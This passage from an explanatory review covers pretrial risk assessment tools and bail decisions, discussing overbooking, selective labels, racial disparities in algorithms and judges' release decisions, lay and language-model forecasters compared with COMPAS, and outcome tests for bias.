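*The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) studied how much overbooking mattered in San Francisco's 2016–17 pilot of the PSA. Some booking charges, such as robbery, automatically led to a recommendation against release. Others, such as misdemeanour stalking, raised the recommended supervision by one level. A violent charge could also trigger the PSA's violence flag.

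The researchers took about 1,700 resolved cases from the public defender's office and recalculated each recommendation using only the charges that led to a conviction. In 27% of cases, the original recommendation was stricter than the recalculated one. The table shows how often charges without a conviction made each part of the assessment more severe.

| Effect of charges without a conviction | Black defendants | Other defendants |
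|---|---|---|
| Automatic recommendation against release | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Violence flag | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| One-level increase | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Stricter final recommendation | 27.2% | 27.5% |

These charges triggered violence flags and automatic recommendations against release more often for Black defendants, but they raised the final recommendation about equally often for both groups. This is because more Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level before the charges were counted, which left less room for an increase. If a county made its table more lenient, a racial gap could appear in the final recommendations too. Judges also see the separate parts of the assessment, so a violence flag could influence them even if it doesn't change the recommendation.

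A conviction is an imperfect measure of whether a charge was justified. Prosecutors sometimes fail to prove a charge against someone who committed the crime, which would make the 27% too high. Lum and colleagues also cite evidence that detention leads some people to plead guilty to charges that would otherwise have failed, which would make it too low.

Courts record who failed to appear, so missed court dates, unlike rearrests, don't depend on whether police detect a crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that studies using this outcome deserve more confidence than studies of rearrest. But people police arrest more often have more court dates to miss, so the past absences that add points on the PSA can still reflect policing. Selective labels also remain a problem.

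### How a tool can look equally accurate when it is not

A hypothetical court has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. A tool labels 400 people in each group high risk, and judges detain 200 of those 400 in each group. The judges detain white defendants mainly when something outside the tool's data, such as a stated plan to flee, points to misconduct, but they detain Black defendants on weaker grounds.

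| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, high risk: misconduct / none | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Released, low risk: misconduct / none | 100 / 500 | 100 / 500 |
| Detained, high risk: would commit misconduct / would not | 150 / 50 | 50 / 150 |
| Accuracy among released defendants | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy among all defendants | 75% | 65% |
| False positive rate among released defendants | 17% | 17% |
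| False positive rate among all defendants | 23% | 33% |

A researcher can observe only the first two rows of counts, which are identical for Black and white defendants. But among all defendants, the tool is less accurate and has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. If the detained groups were swapped, the tool would be worse for white defendants, and the researcher would see the same data.

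### Estimating the missing outcomes

One remedy is **imputation**, filling in each detained defendant's outcome based on released defendants with the same recorded facts. In the example, half of the released high-risk defendants commit misconduct, so a researcher would assume that half of the detained ones would too. The estimated accuracy would then be 70% for both groups, which is wrong for both and hides the gap between them.

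Imputation assumes that judges have no information related to misconduct beyond the recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a gang tattoo and expressions of remorse as examples of things a judge may notice but a data set may omit. If judges detain people partly because of such things, detained defendants differ from released defendants who have the same recorded facts.

A second remedy uses differences in leniency between judges. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) explains it with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned her cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants.

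No real judge releases every defendant, so researchers estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants by extending the trend across judges with different release rates. For example, suppose that for judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, the misconduct rates among those released are 26%, 28% and 30%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 32% for all defendants. Researchers do this separately for Black and white defendants.

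Researchers can use this method without knowing what the judges noticed, and even if judges disagree about who is riskiest. It assumes that cases are assigned effectively at random and that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges, which researchers cannot confirm from the data. That assumption is safer when some judges already release almost everyone.

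A third remedy is **bounding**, which gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. If the researcher in the example assumes nothing about the detained defendants, anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct if released. The tool's accuracy could then be between 60% and 80% for each group, so it could be up to 20 percentage points more accurate for either one.

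A narrower range requires an assumption about how much detained and released defendants differ. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general method in which the researcher limits how far the misconduct rate of detained defendants can differ from that of released defendants with the same recorded facts. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the range in the example shrinks to 68–72% for each group. The true figures, 75% and 65%, fall outside that range, so this limit is too strict. The limit can come from the researcher's judgement, from a related outcome that is easier to observe, or from differences in judges' leniency.

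Researchers can also calculate how much people with unobserved outcomes would have to differ from those with observed outcomes to overturn a finding. Rambachan and colleagues did this with loan data from an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Someone who knows the bank can judge whether a difference large enough to eliminate that gap in accuracy is plausible.

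Some studies combine these remedies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used lenient judges to estimate missing outcomes, and tried a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies bounds to the trade-off between a tool's fairness and its accuracy, although its applications to real data were still in progress.

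### Measuring discrimination in an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used judges' leniency to study 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm on the outcomes of released defendants, using the current offence and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. The algorithm recommended release for everyone below a risk threshold, which they set so that the overall release rate would match the city's actual rate of 73%.

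They defined discrimination as a difference in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning whether they would miss court or be rearrested if released. If m is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, the measure is:

(1 − m) × (release gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct) + m × (release gap among defendants who would)

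Each gap is the recommended release rate for white defendants minus the rate for Black defendants.

The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They used the same method to estimate the share of each group who would commit misconduct if released and whom the algorithm would release, which was 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants. Dividing the second share by the first shows that the algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would. The gap in release rates among defendants who would not commit misconduct was smaller and not statistically significant.

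Overall, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This was 76% of the raw 10.4-point gap. A simpler formula, modelled on a widely used pretrial tool, gave a similar gap of 6.7 points.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the measure using only released defendants, without correcting for selective labels. The result was only 1.2 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, so selective labels made the gap in New York look only slightly smaller. The effect could be larger in a court that detains a larger share of defendants, because more outcomes would be missing.

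Under this definition, discrimination can occur even if no one intends it and the algorithm doesn't use race. The definition is close to the error-rate balance that ProPublica looked for, so the objections from the COMPAS dispute apply, including that unequal base rates alone can produce a gap. Because misconduct includes rearrest, two people with the same "potential for misconduct" may not behave the same way if police are quicker to arrest one of them. Using lenient judges addresses the missing outcomes but not this difference in arrests.

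Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later traced the gap to the algorithm's inputs in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They showed that in a simple additive formula, each input contributes to the gap by its weight multiplied by the racial difference in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, and such a conviction raised the score. Together, the 12 inputs raised Black defendants' predicted risk by a net 2.5 percentage points, or 8%.

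The researchers then subtracted the racial difference from each input and corrected the training data for selective labels. Together, these changes removed the racial gap and reduced the algorithm's mean squared error, a standard measure of prediction error, by 12.1%. The accuracy gain came from the correction for selective labels, which barely changed the racial gap on its own. The adjusted algorithm uses race explicitly, and the researchers say its legal status is unclear.

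The results were similar when only missed court dates counted as misconduct. This suggests that unequal policing of new offences does not explain the whole gap, although past policing may still have shaped the criminal records the algorithm uses.

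## Lay forecasters and risk tools given the same facts

Comparing a risk tool with real judges is hard because detained defendants' outcomes are missing and release decisions depend on more than predicted risk. Experiments can avoid both problems by asking people to predict reoffending among past defendants, whose records show any later arrests. Researchers then compare these predictions with a tool's predictions for the same defendants.

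### The Broward County experiment

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's dataset. They hired 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants, so 20 people judged each defendant.

The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile charges, but not race. Participants predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, they learned whether it was correct, based on new arrests, and how accurate they had been so far.

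Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) shows that their accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant, which was right 67.0% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, which was not significantly different. The finding that laypeople match COMPAS therefore applies to the majority vote of 20 people, while the average individual did slightly worse than COMPAS.

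The table shows the error rates collected by Farič and Bratko (2025) in *Machine bias: new experiments with COMPAS data*. The last column is for a simple formula that Dressel and Farid fitted to the Broward County data using only age and number of prior convictions.

| | People not told race | People told race | COMPAS | Two-fact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
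| False positive rate, white defendants | 27% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29% | 30% | 31% | 22% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40% | 42% | 48% | 46% |

People who did not know the defendants' race still made the same kind of racially unequal errors as COMPAS. Their false positive rates differed by 10 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 15 for COMPAS.

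*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on random subsets of the same 1,000 defendants and found a larger gap for people (20 points) than for COMPAS (8 points). The COMPAS scores were the same in both analyses, so the change in the COMPAS gap from 15 to 8 points shows how much these gaps depend on which defendants are in the sample. The earlier comparison therefore does not establish that people are fairer.

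People and COMPAS made the same prediction for 69% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Tan and colleagues tried to make use of the disagreements by building models that combined human ratings with COMPAS scores, but this hardly helped. Among defendants on whom people and COMPAS disagreed, a model that used the case facts and the participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the COMPAS score raised it to 0.60.

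Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using 137 features. The company behind the tool, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 are "needs factors" that do not enter the risk score. If so, it is less surprising that a formula using only two facts did as well as COMPAS, but the error rates in the table stay the same.

Bansak raised a different objection, that courts need reliable probabilities and not just yes-or-no answers. He treated the share of the 20 participants who answered yes as the crowd's estimate of a defendant's risk. These estimates were too often close to 0% or 100%, and two statistical models fitted to the same facts came closer to the actual rates. The yes-or-no question probably explains some of this overconfidence. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and the crowd's estimate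 will be 100%.

### When participants knew the defendant's race

Dressel and Farid repeated the experiment with 400 new participants and added race to the descriptions. Accuracy was 66.5%, almost the same as before. The gap in false positive rates grew from 10 to 14 points, but the researchers found insufficient evidence that knowing race affected overall accuracy or fairness.

In the same data, Tan and colleagues found that participants who knew defendants' race rated Black defendants about 0.14 points higher and white defendants about 0.16 points lower on a ten-point risk scale than those who did not. The two rounds, with and without race, had different participants, so this slight shift may partly reflect who took part.

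A follow-up experiment found a small effect in the other direction. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) showed participants identical profiles with either no race given or a label and photo presenting the defendant as white or Black. Participants predicted reoffending for 53.4% of the profiles without race, 55.0% of those labeled white and 54.0% of those labeled Black. The differences were statistically significant but tiny. Participants who suspect that a study is about race may answer more carefully, so these results are weak evidence about how people behave when they don't feel watched.

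### Why hiding race leaves a gap

Participants, like race-blind tools, relied mainly on facts that are distributed differently across racial groups. Tan and colleagues modelled the participants' ratings and found that the number of prior convictions mattered most, followed by age. The same two facts mattered most for COMPAS, but participants gave more weight than COMPAS did to prior convictions and to whether the charge was a felony.

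Suppose participants predict reoffending for everyone with at least three prior convictions. If, among defendants who would not reoffend, 40 of 100 Black defendants and 25 of 100 white defendants have that many convictions, the false positive rates will be 40% and 25%, even if no participant knows or guesses anyone's race.

The formula based on age and prior convictions had a gap of about 20 points, wider than the gap for people or COMPAS in Dressel and Farid's comparison. Farič and Bratko also fitted their own models to the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County. With six facts that did not include race, the false positive rates were 29% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants. Adding race raised the rate for Black defendants only to 31%, and the rate for white defendants stayed at 15%.

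Feedback may have strengthened the pattern among Dressel and Farid's participants. They were learning which kinds of defendants had been rearrested in Broward County, so any unequal policing in those records could have shaped what they learned.

Farič and Bratko note that people, COMPAS and simple models are all roughly 65–67% accurate, with similar racial patterns of error. They attribute this partly to inequalities in arrests, sentencing and economic conditions. Their models don't test that explanation, and the similar accuracy could simply mean that a few facts about a person's record are of limited use in predicting the next two years.

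A racial gap in race-blind predictions is therefore not evidence that the participants were prejudiced, and hiding race from a judge would not be enough to remove the gap.

### Feedback, base rates and extra facts

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) argue in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that Dressel and Farid's task was unusually favourable to people, because participants saw only a few relevant facts, got immediate feedback, and judged a group in which almost half reoffended. Lin and colleagues varied all three in experiments with 645 participants, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and earned more for better forecasts.

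Two of the experiments used the same 1,000 Broward County defendants. Participants predicted any new arrest in one experiment and a new violent arrest, which was much rarer, in the other. The table shows the share of correct predictions, counting a probability above 50% as a prediction of rearrest. For participants who got feedback, it covers only their last ten answers, after they had time to learn.

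| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Formula fitted to the same facts | 68% | 89% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that feedback probably explains why laypeople did so well in the original study. The table only partly supports this. Removing feedback lowered participants' scores by just two points when they predicted any new arrest, but by 23 points when they predicted violent arrests. Feedback mattered most when the base rate was low, because people without feedback greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

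At 60% accuracy, about 40 of every 100 predictions were wrong. At most 11 of those errors could be missed reoffenders, so about 29 or more were false positives among the 89 people who had no violent arrest, a rate of at least about a third. These false positives could widen or narrow a racial gap, depending on how many people in each group are close to the 50% line.

COMPAS's 89% accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody will be arrested for violence, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. They used two sets of records scored with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk tool common in probation and sentencing. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, while others saw descriptions of ten risk factors, including education, employment and substance use.

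The extra facts improved a statistical model's predictions but barely improved participants' predictions. In one set of records, 9% of people on probation were later reincarcerated. When participants saw the fuller descriptions, the half they rated riskiest included 58% of those later reincarcerated, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half included 74% according to the LSI-R and 80% according to the researchers' own model.

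Judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released, and many kinds of pretrial misconduct are uncommon. Both facts make courts more like the conditions in which people predicted badly. Regular reports on outcomes might correct a judge's tendency to overestimate risk, but Lin and colleagues expect that improving how judges rank defendants by risk would be harder.

### In-group bias and balanced data

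The set of cases people see may also affect how their errors differ by race. Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, gave each respondent a set of real Broward County defendants balanced by race and by whether the person had reoffended. Half the respondents were Black and half were white, and none of them got feedback.

The respondents' predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, but their error rates for Black and white defendants were considerably closer together. Respondents of both races tended to favour defendants of their own race, though the effect was fairly small.

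Biswas and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the balanced cases and the lack of feedback. Balancing the sample does not by itself change a fixed rule's false positive or false negative rate, so the respondents must have judged defendants differently from earlier participants. Without feedback, they may not have learned the link between a long record and rearrest as well. Less informative predictions can have more equal error rates because they separate people less, as Corbett-Davies and Goel showed when they blurred the scores of Black defendants. The survey also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

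The researchers also trained two statistical models, one on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. The model trained on balanced data was substantially fairer by the same measure. But a model trained as if both groups reoffended equally often may give misleading probabilities in a court where recorded rearrest rates differ.

### What a hearing adds

Participants in these experiments read a few lines in which every fact was relevant to risk, whereas a commissioner in Dane County hears from two lawyers and reads a police account of the incident. Lin and colleagues point out that real cases also include inconsistent, irrelevant and potentially biasing information, such as a defendant's demeanour. Some of it could help a judge notice a danger that a tool misses, and some could mislead the judge. Experiments that leave it out cannot show which effect is larger, or whether that differs by the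 defendant's race.

However, judges may use less of this information than they hear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. In that respect, a short written description may be closer to real decision-making than it seems.

Unlike judges, the participants were laypeople whose mistakes could not put anyone in jail. They predicted arrests over two years rather than missed court dates before trial. A judge decides alone, so the average participant's 62% accuracy is a fairer comparison than the crowd's 67%.

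### Language models as forecasters

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, put Dressel and Farid's question about the same 1,000 defendants to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, which are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. On average, the models' accuracy was less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS. They agreed with the human majority on 83–87% of defendants but with COMPAS on only 60–67%.

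All three models predicted reoffending too often, while people and COMPAS predicted it at close to the actual rate. At similar accuracy, predicting reoffending more often means more false positives and fewer false negatives. The models predicted reoffending almost 50% more often for Black defendants than for white or Hispanic defendants, but relative to each group's actual rate, they overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants, then white defendants, then Black defendants. Mallari and colleagues reported accuracy and the share of defendants predicted to reoffend for each racial group, but not false positive and false negative rates, so their results cannot be added to the table of error rates above.

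Stating the defendant's race changed the models' accuracy, but in no consistent direction. Telling the models to ignore race and treat discrimination as illegal also had mixed effects. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same, while Llama predicted that far fewer defendants would reoffend and became less accurate. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants.

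People, COMPAS and fitted formulas all reach similar accuracy on these few facts. This suggests that newer models, though far more capable than those older ones, may not do much better without more information.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini predicted which defendants were most likely to reoffend. It relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, although these did not predict reoffending in that group, and its predictions added nothing to an ordinary statistical prediction.

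*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 200 pairs of case descriptions based on Broward County records, changing only the defendant's name or race within each pair. The model's answers changed more often in these pairs than in the study's invented criminal cases, but the rate for the invented cases was pooled across 11 models, some of which had little bias. These rates show whether answers depend on the defendant's name or race, but not which group gets the harsher prediction or which answer in a pair is right.

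## Racial gaps in judges' release decisions

In many American courts, judges release white defendants more often than Black defendants or set lower bail for white defendants. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this gap comes from discrimination by the judges.

### What a raw gap leaves out

Between January and November 2025, volunteers for La Defensa, a Los Angeles group that campaigns for changes to the legal system, watched 140 criminal cases in the county's courts. Hernández (2026) reports in *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos* that bail averaged $157,700 for defendants who looked Latino to the volunteers, more than 15 times the average for white defendants and nearly three times the average for Black defendants.

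The court replied that many of the findings did not seem to account for the seriousness of the charge or for criminal history. The court has standard bail amounts for each crime, so a group facing more serious charges will have higher bail even if judges ignore ethnicity. La Defensa's report states that charges alone could not explain the gap, but it does not list the charges, so readers cannot check this. The volunteers did not always learn about a defendant's record, and they saw 140 of roughly 272,000 cases.

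A few very large amounts can also distort an average. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Money Bail and the Los Angeles County Jail System* (2022) found that among people awaiting trial in the county's jails on one day in May 2022, the median bail was $235,000 but the average was $1,067,265. If 50 of the 140 defendants looked Latino, a single bail of $5 million would add $100,000 to their average. But Vera's analysis gives La Defensa some support, because it found that bail was often higher for Black and Latino people even after controlling for the level of the charge.

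In November 2025, La Defensa asked the court for ten years of data, which it had not received by July 2026. Bail practice may have changed since the volunteers' visits, because California's Supreme Court has now ordered courts to set bail that defendants can afford (Daily Journal, *California cash bail system takes another hit*, 2026).

Even complete court records would not settle whether racial gaps in release decisions reflect discrimination by judges, because the records omit some of what judges notice and may reflect unequal policing. Researchers can test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but they can't run a similar test with fictitious defendants in bail hearings.

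### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by looking at the results of decisions. Suppose the riskiest white defendants a judge is willing to release have a 30% chance of misconduct, while the riskiest Black defendants the judge will release have a 20% chance. With a single standard, the two rates would be equal, so a higher misconduct rate among white defendants at this margin suggests that the judge is stricter with Black defendants. The test has to use defendants at the margin because of infra-marginality, which *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes as a known weakness of tests that compare averages.

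In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) applied the test in Miami and Philadelphia. Court records don't show which defendants were at the margin of release, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who received cases effectively at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 white defendants, a lenient judge releases 80, and three more of the lenient judge's defendants are rearrested. The two judges' defendants are alike on average, so the ten extra releases account for the three extra rearrests, a rate of 30%. If ten extra releases of Black defendants lead to only one extra rearrest, their rate is 10%, and the gap at the margin is 20 percentage points.

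The study covered 256,253 cases. Black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail, and when they did, the amount averaged $9,923 more. The outcome was rearrest before the case ended. The table shows how much higher the rearrest rate was for marginal white defendants than for marginal Black defendants. The estimates come from the study's *Online Appendix* (2020), and the ranges are calculated from its standard errors.

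| | Gap at the margin (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 22 | 2 to 42 |
| Miami | 26 | 4 to 49 |
| Philadelphia | 5 | −31 to 40 |

The combined estimate is large and statistically significant, but it depends mainly on Miami, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from very small to very large. The Philadelphia estimate is too imprecise to show bias or rule it out. A separate Philadelphia estimate, based on missed court dates instead of rearrests, is close to zero but also too imprecise to settle the question. A simple comparison not limited to defendants at the margin of release gave a gap of less than one point in the opposite direction, and could have led a researcher to conclude that judges slightly favoured Black defendants.

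Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think inaccurate stereotypes explain their result better than hostility does. In Miami, white judges released 55.7% of white defendants and 53.5% of Black defendants, and Black judges released 55.2% and 53.0%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points for both groups of judges. Bias also seemed larger among inexperienced part-time judges, who may rely more on quick generalisations. Black defendants in the two cities were only 6% more likely than white defendants to be rearrested, but 50% more likely to be rearrested for a violent crime. In the theory of stereotypes the researchers use, people exaggerate the most distinctive differences between groups, so judges might overestimate the danger of releasing Black defendants in general. This evidence is only suggestive, because the separate estimates of bias for white and Black judges were very imprecise.

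### The dispute over what the test detects

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that if judges care about anything besides race and the chance of misconduct, the outcome test can find bias where there is none, miss real bias, or suggest bias against the wrong group.

In a hypothetical court, a judge rates how threatening each defendant seems, from 0 to 10, and Black and white defendants get the same range of ratings. For defendants of either race, the judge accepts a risk of up to 50% at a rating of 0 and lowers that limit by 4 percentage points for each step up the scale. Both groups' risk is 10% at a rating of 0, but it rises by 4 points per step for white defendants and 1 point per step for Black defendants, so white defendants are riskier at any given rating above 0.

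| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating the judge releases | 5 | 8 |
| Judge's limit at that rating | 30% | 18% |
| Actual risk at that rating | 30% | 18% |

The outcome test would show a 12-point gap and suggest bias against Black defendants. But the judge applies the same limit to people with the same rating, and releases more Black defendants than white ones.

The test works if the judge's limit varies only by race, which Canay and colleagues consider unrealistic. Many courts instruct judges to weigh how serious any new crime might be as well as how likely it is, and some judges may consider whether a defendant would lose a job if jailed. Judges may also be prejudiced about weight, accent or disability. Any of these factors can invalidate the test, even if the factor is unrelated to race, like the threat rating in the example. If the limit did vary only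 by race, misconduct at the margin should rise steadily from the strictest judges to the most lenient, but it does not appear to do so in the Miami and Philadelphia estimates.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang responded by correcting their formal definition of bias. The original compared a judge's limits for Black and white defendants who were otherwise identical, which would make the judge in the example unbiased. The corrected definition compares the limits at the margin, 30% and 18%, which would make the same judge biased. The correction makes the test consistent with the definition, but some readers would not call what the definition now covers "bias".

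Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends the test on the narrower ground that it can show that a judge is not ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct. The judge in the example releases a white defendant with a 30% risk and detains a Black defendant rated 9, whose risk is 19%. If the law says that only the risk of misconduct should count, these decisions depart from the law to the Black defendant's disadvantage, whatever the motive. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, adds in a summary of Hull's work that such a result does not prove a taste for discrimination, because false beliefs or systematic mistakes could also produce it.

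The Miami result is reasonable evidence that judges did not just release the people with the lowest risk of rearrest, but it is weak evidence about why. Unequal policing could mean that the true bias was larger. If police were quicker to rearrest Black defendants who offended, the records would overstate misconduct by Black defendants at the margin of release and make the racial gap look too small.

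### Comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) tried to measure how much of a release gap comes from discrimination, which the outcome test doesn't do. They used the same New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 as in their study of an algorithm, and asked whether judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate.

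Their approach follows the legal idea of disparate impact, which concerns a policy's effects rather than anyone's intentions. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement applied to everyone, but it held back Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. Similarly, the researchers treat a defendant's potential for misconduct as the only legitimate basis for deciding whom to release. They do not adjust for criminal records, because judges' use of those records could be one source of the disparity.

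The method starts with how New York assigned judges, who rotated through day and night shifts at each county's courthouse. Most defendants saw a judge soon after arrest, so police and lawyers had little chance to choose one. Judges on similar shifts in the same courtroom therefore got similar mixes of defendants. Among white defendants, and separately among Black defendants, the share who would commit misconduct if released was thus about the same for every judge.

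Next, the researchers estimate those two shares by extending the trend across judges to one who releases everybody. They can then calculate release rates for people with the same potential for misconduct, even though nobody knows which detained people would have committed it. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical judge.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 100 | 100 |
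| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 30 | 40 |
| Released, no misconduct | 63 | 51 |
| Released, misconduct | 18 | 18 |
| Release rate among people who would not commit misconduct | 63 of 70 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Release rate among people who would | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The judge releases 81 white and 69 Black defendants, a raw gap of 12 points. The gap is 5 points among defendants who would not commit misconduct and 15 points among those who would. Since 35% of all defendants would commit misconduct, the weighted average of these two gaps is 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 15 = 8.5 points. The other 3.5 points of the raw gap arise because more of the Black defendants would commit misconduct.

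In the real data, judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap was 6.8 points when the researchers compared cases from the same courtrooms and times. A gap of 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8, remained between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The researchers call the 62% their most conservative estimate and round it to two-thirds.

By the most conservative estimate, 87% of the judges made decisions with a disparate impact. The disparity was larger among strict judges, judges who saw a smaller share of Black defendants, and judges who were not newly appointed. The last result seems to conflict with the earlier study's finding that inexperienced judges were more biased, but the studies covered different cities and measured different things.

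When the researchers also adjusted for criminal history, type of crime and other case facts, the 4.2-point disparity fell to 3.5 points. A study that adjusted for these facts by default would therefore have missed part of the disparity.

The study's definitions of release and misconduct could affect the estimate. The researchers counted people who paid bail as released, so differences in wealth might contribute to the gap. They also counted rearrests as misconduct, although New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court. But the main finding held when they changed these definitions. The method also takes existing inequalities in policing, housing and employment as given, so a judge with no disparity on this measure could still be part of an unfair system.

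The figures also predate New York's bail reform, which took effect in 2020. *New York bail reform at 5* (2026) reports, from statewide data up to 2024, that judges now detain far fewer people than they would have under earlier practice, but that racial disparities in who gets bail remain significant. Those disparities cannot be compared with the two-thirds estimate, so it is unclear how much of the current gap is between people with the same misconduct potential.

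### Racial bias and statistical discrimination

Even judges who have no prejudice and make no systematic mistakes can treat people of different races differently when they have the same misconduct potential. A judge sees only signs of risk and may, knowingly or not, also use race to estimate it. Economists call this **statistical discrimination** when the estimates are accurate. **Racial bias** means that the judge holds racial groups to different standards or has false beliefs about their risk.

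Suppose a judge releases a white defendant and detains a Black defendant with the same charge and record. Each row of the table shows a different possible reason. Each cell gives the figure for the white defendant first.

| | Actual risk | Judge's estimate | Highest risk the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical discrimination | 28% / 32% | 28% / 32% | 30% / 30% |
| Racial bias: different standards | 28% / 28% | 28% / 28% | 30% / 20% |
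| Racial bias: false stereotype | 28% / 28% | 28% / 36% | 30% / 30% |

The actual risks are averages for people with those facts. In the first row, Black defendants commit misconduct slightly more often than white defendants with the same charge and record, so the judge's estimate is accurate. But 68 of every 100 such Black defendants would not commit misconduct, and the judge detains them all while releasing white defendants who also would not commit misconduct.

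An outcome test can detect both kinds of racial bias but not accurate statistical discrimination, because a judge who discriminates in that way applies the same standard to everyone and estimates risk correctly. The New York measure captures all three without separating them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull note that US judges are not allowed to discriminate by race even when race carries information about risk. Some people would still not call the judge in the first row unfair, for the same reason that some defended COMPAS as calibrated.

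To separate the causes in New York, the researchers modelled how judges differ in their standards and in their skill at recognising risk. This requires more assumptions than the two-thirds estimate. The results suggested that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed to the gap. Black defendants' higher average risk widened it. Judges also had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, which narrowed the gap, because imprecise information can give a judge less reason to single out any defendant as too risky to release.

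The researchers also simulated quotas that would require judges to release particular shares of white and Black defendants. Quotas for only the most discriminatory judges reduced the average disparity by 36%, and quotas for every judge almost eliminated it. But quotas set to close the raw release gap created a small disparity against white defendants, because part of that gap reflects a difference in risk.

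### The facts judges use

None of these studies observes how a judge reaches a decision. Other researchers have tried to reproduce judges' decisions with simple rules. In a 2001 study of bail decisions in the United Kingdom, Dhami and Ayton found that short decision trees could model them well. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

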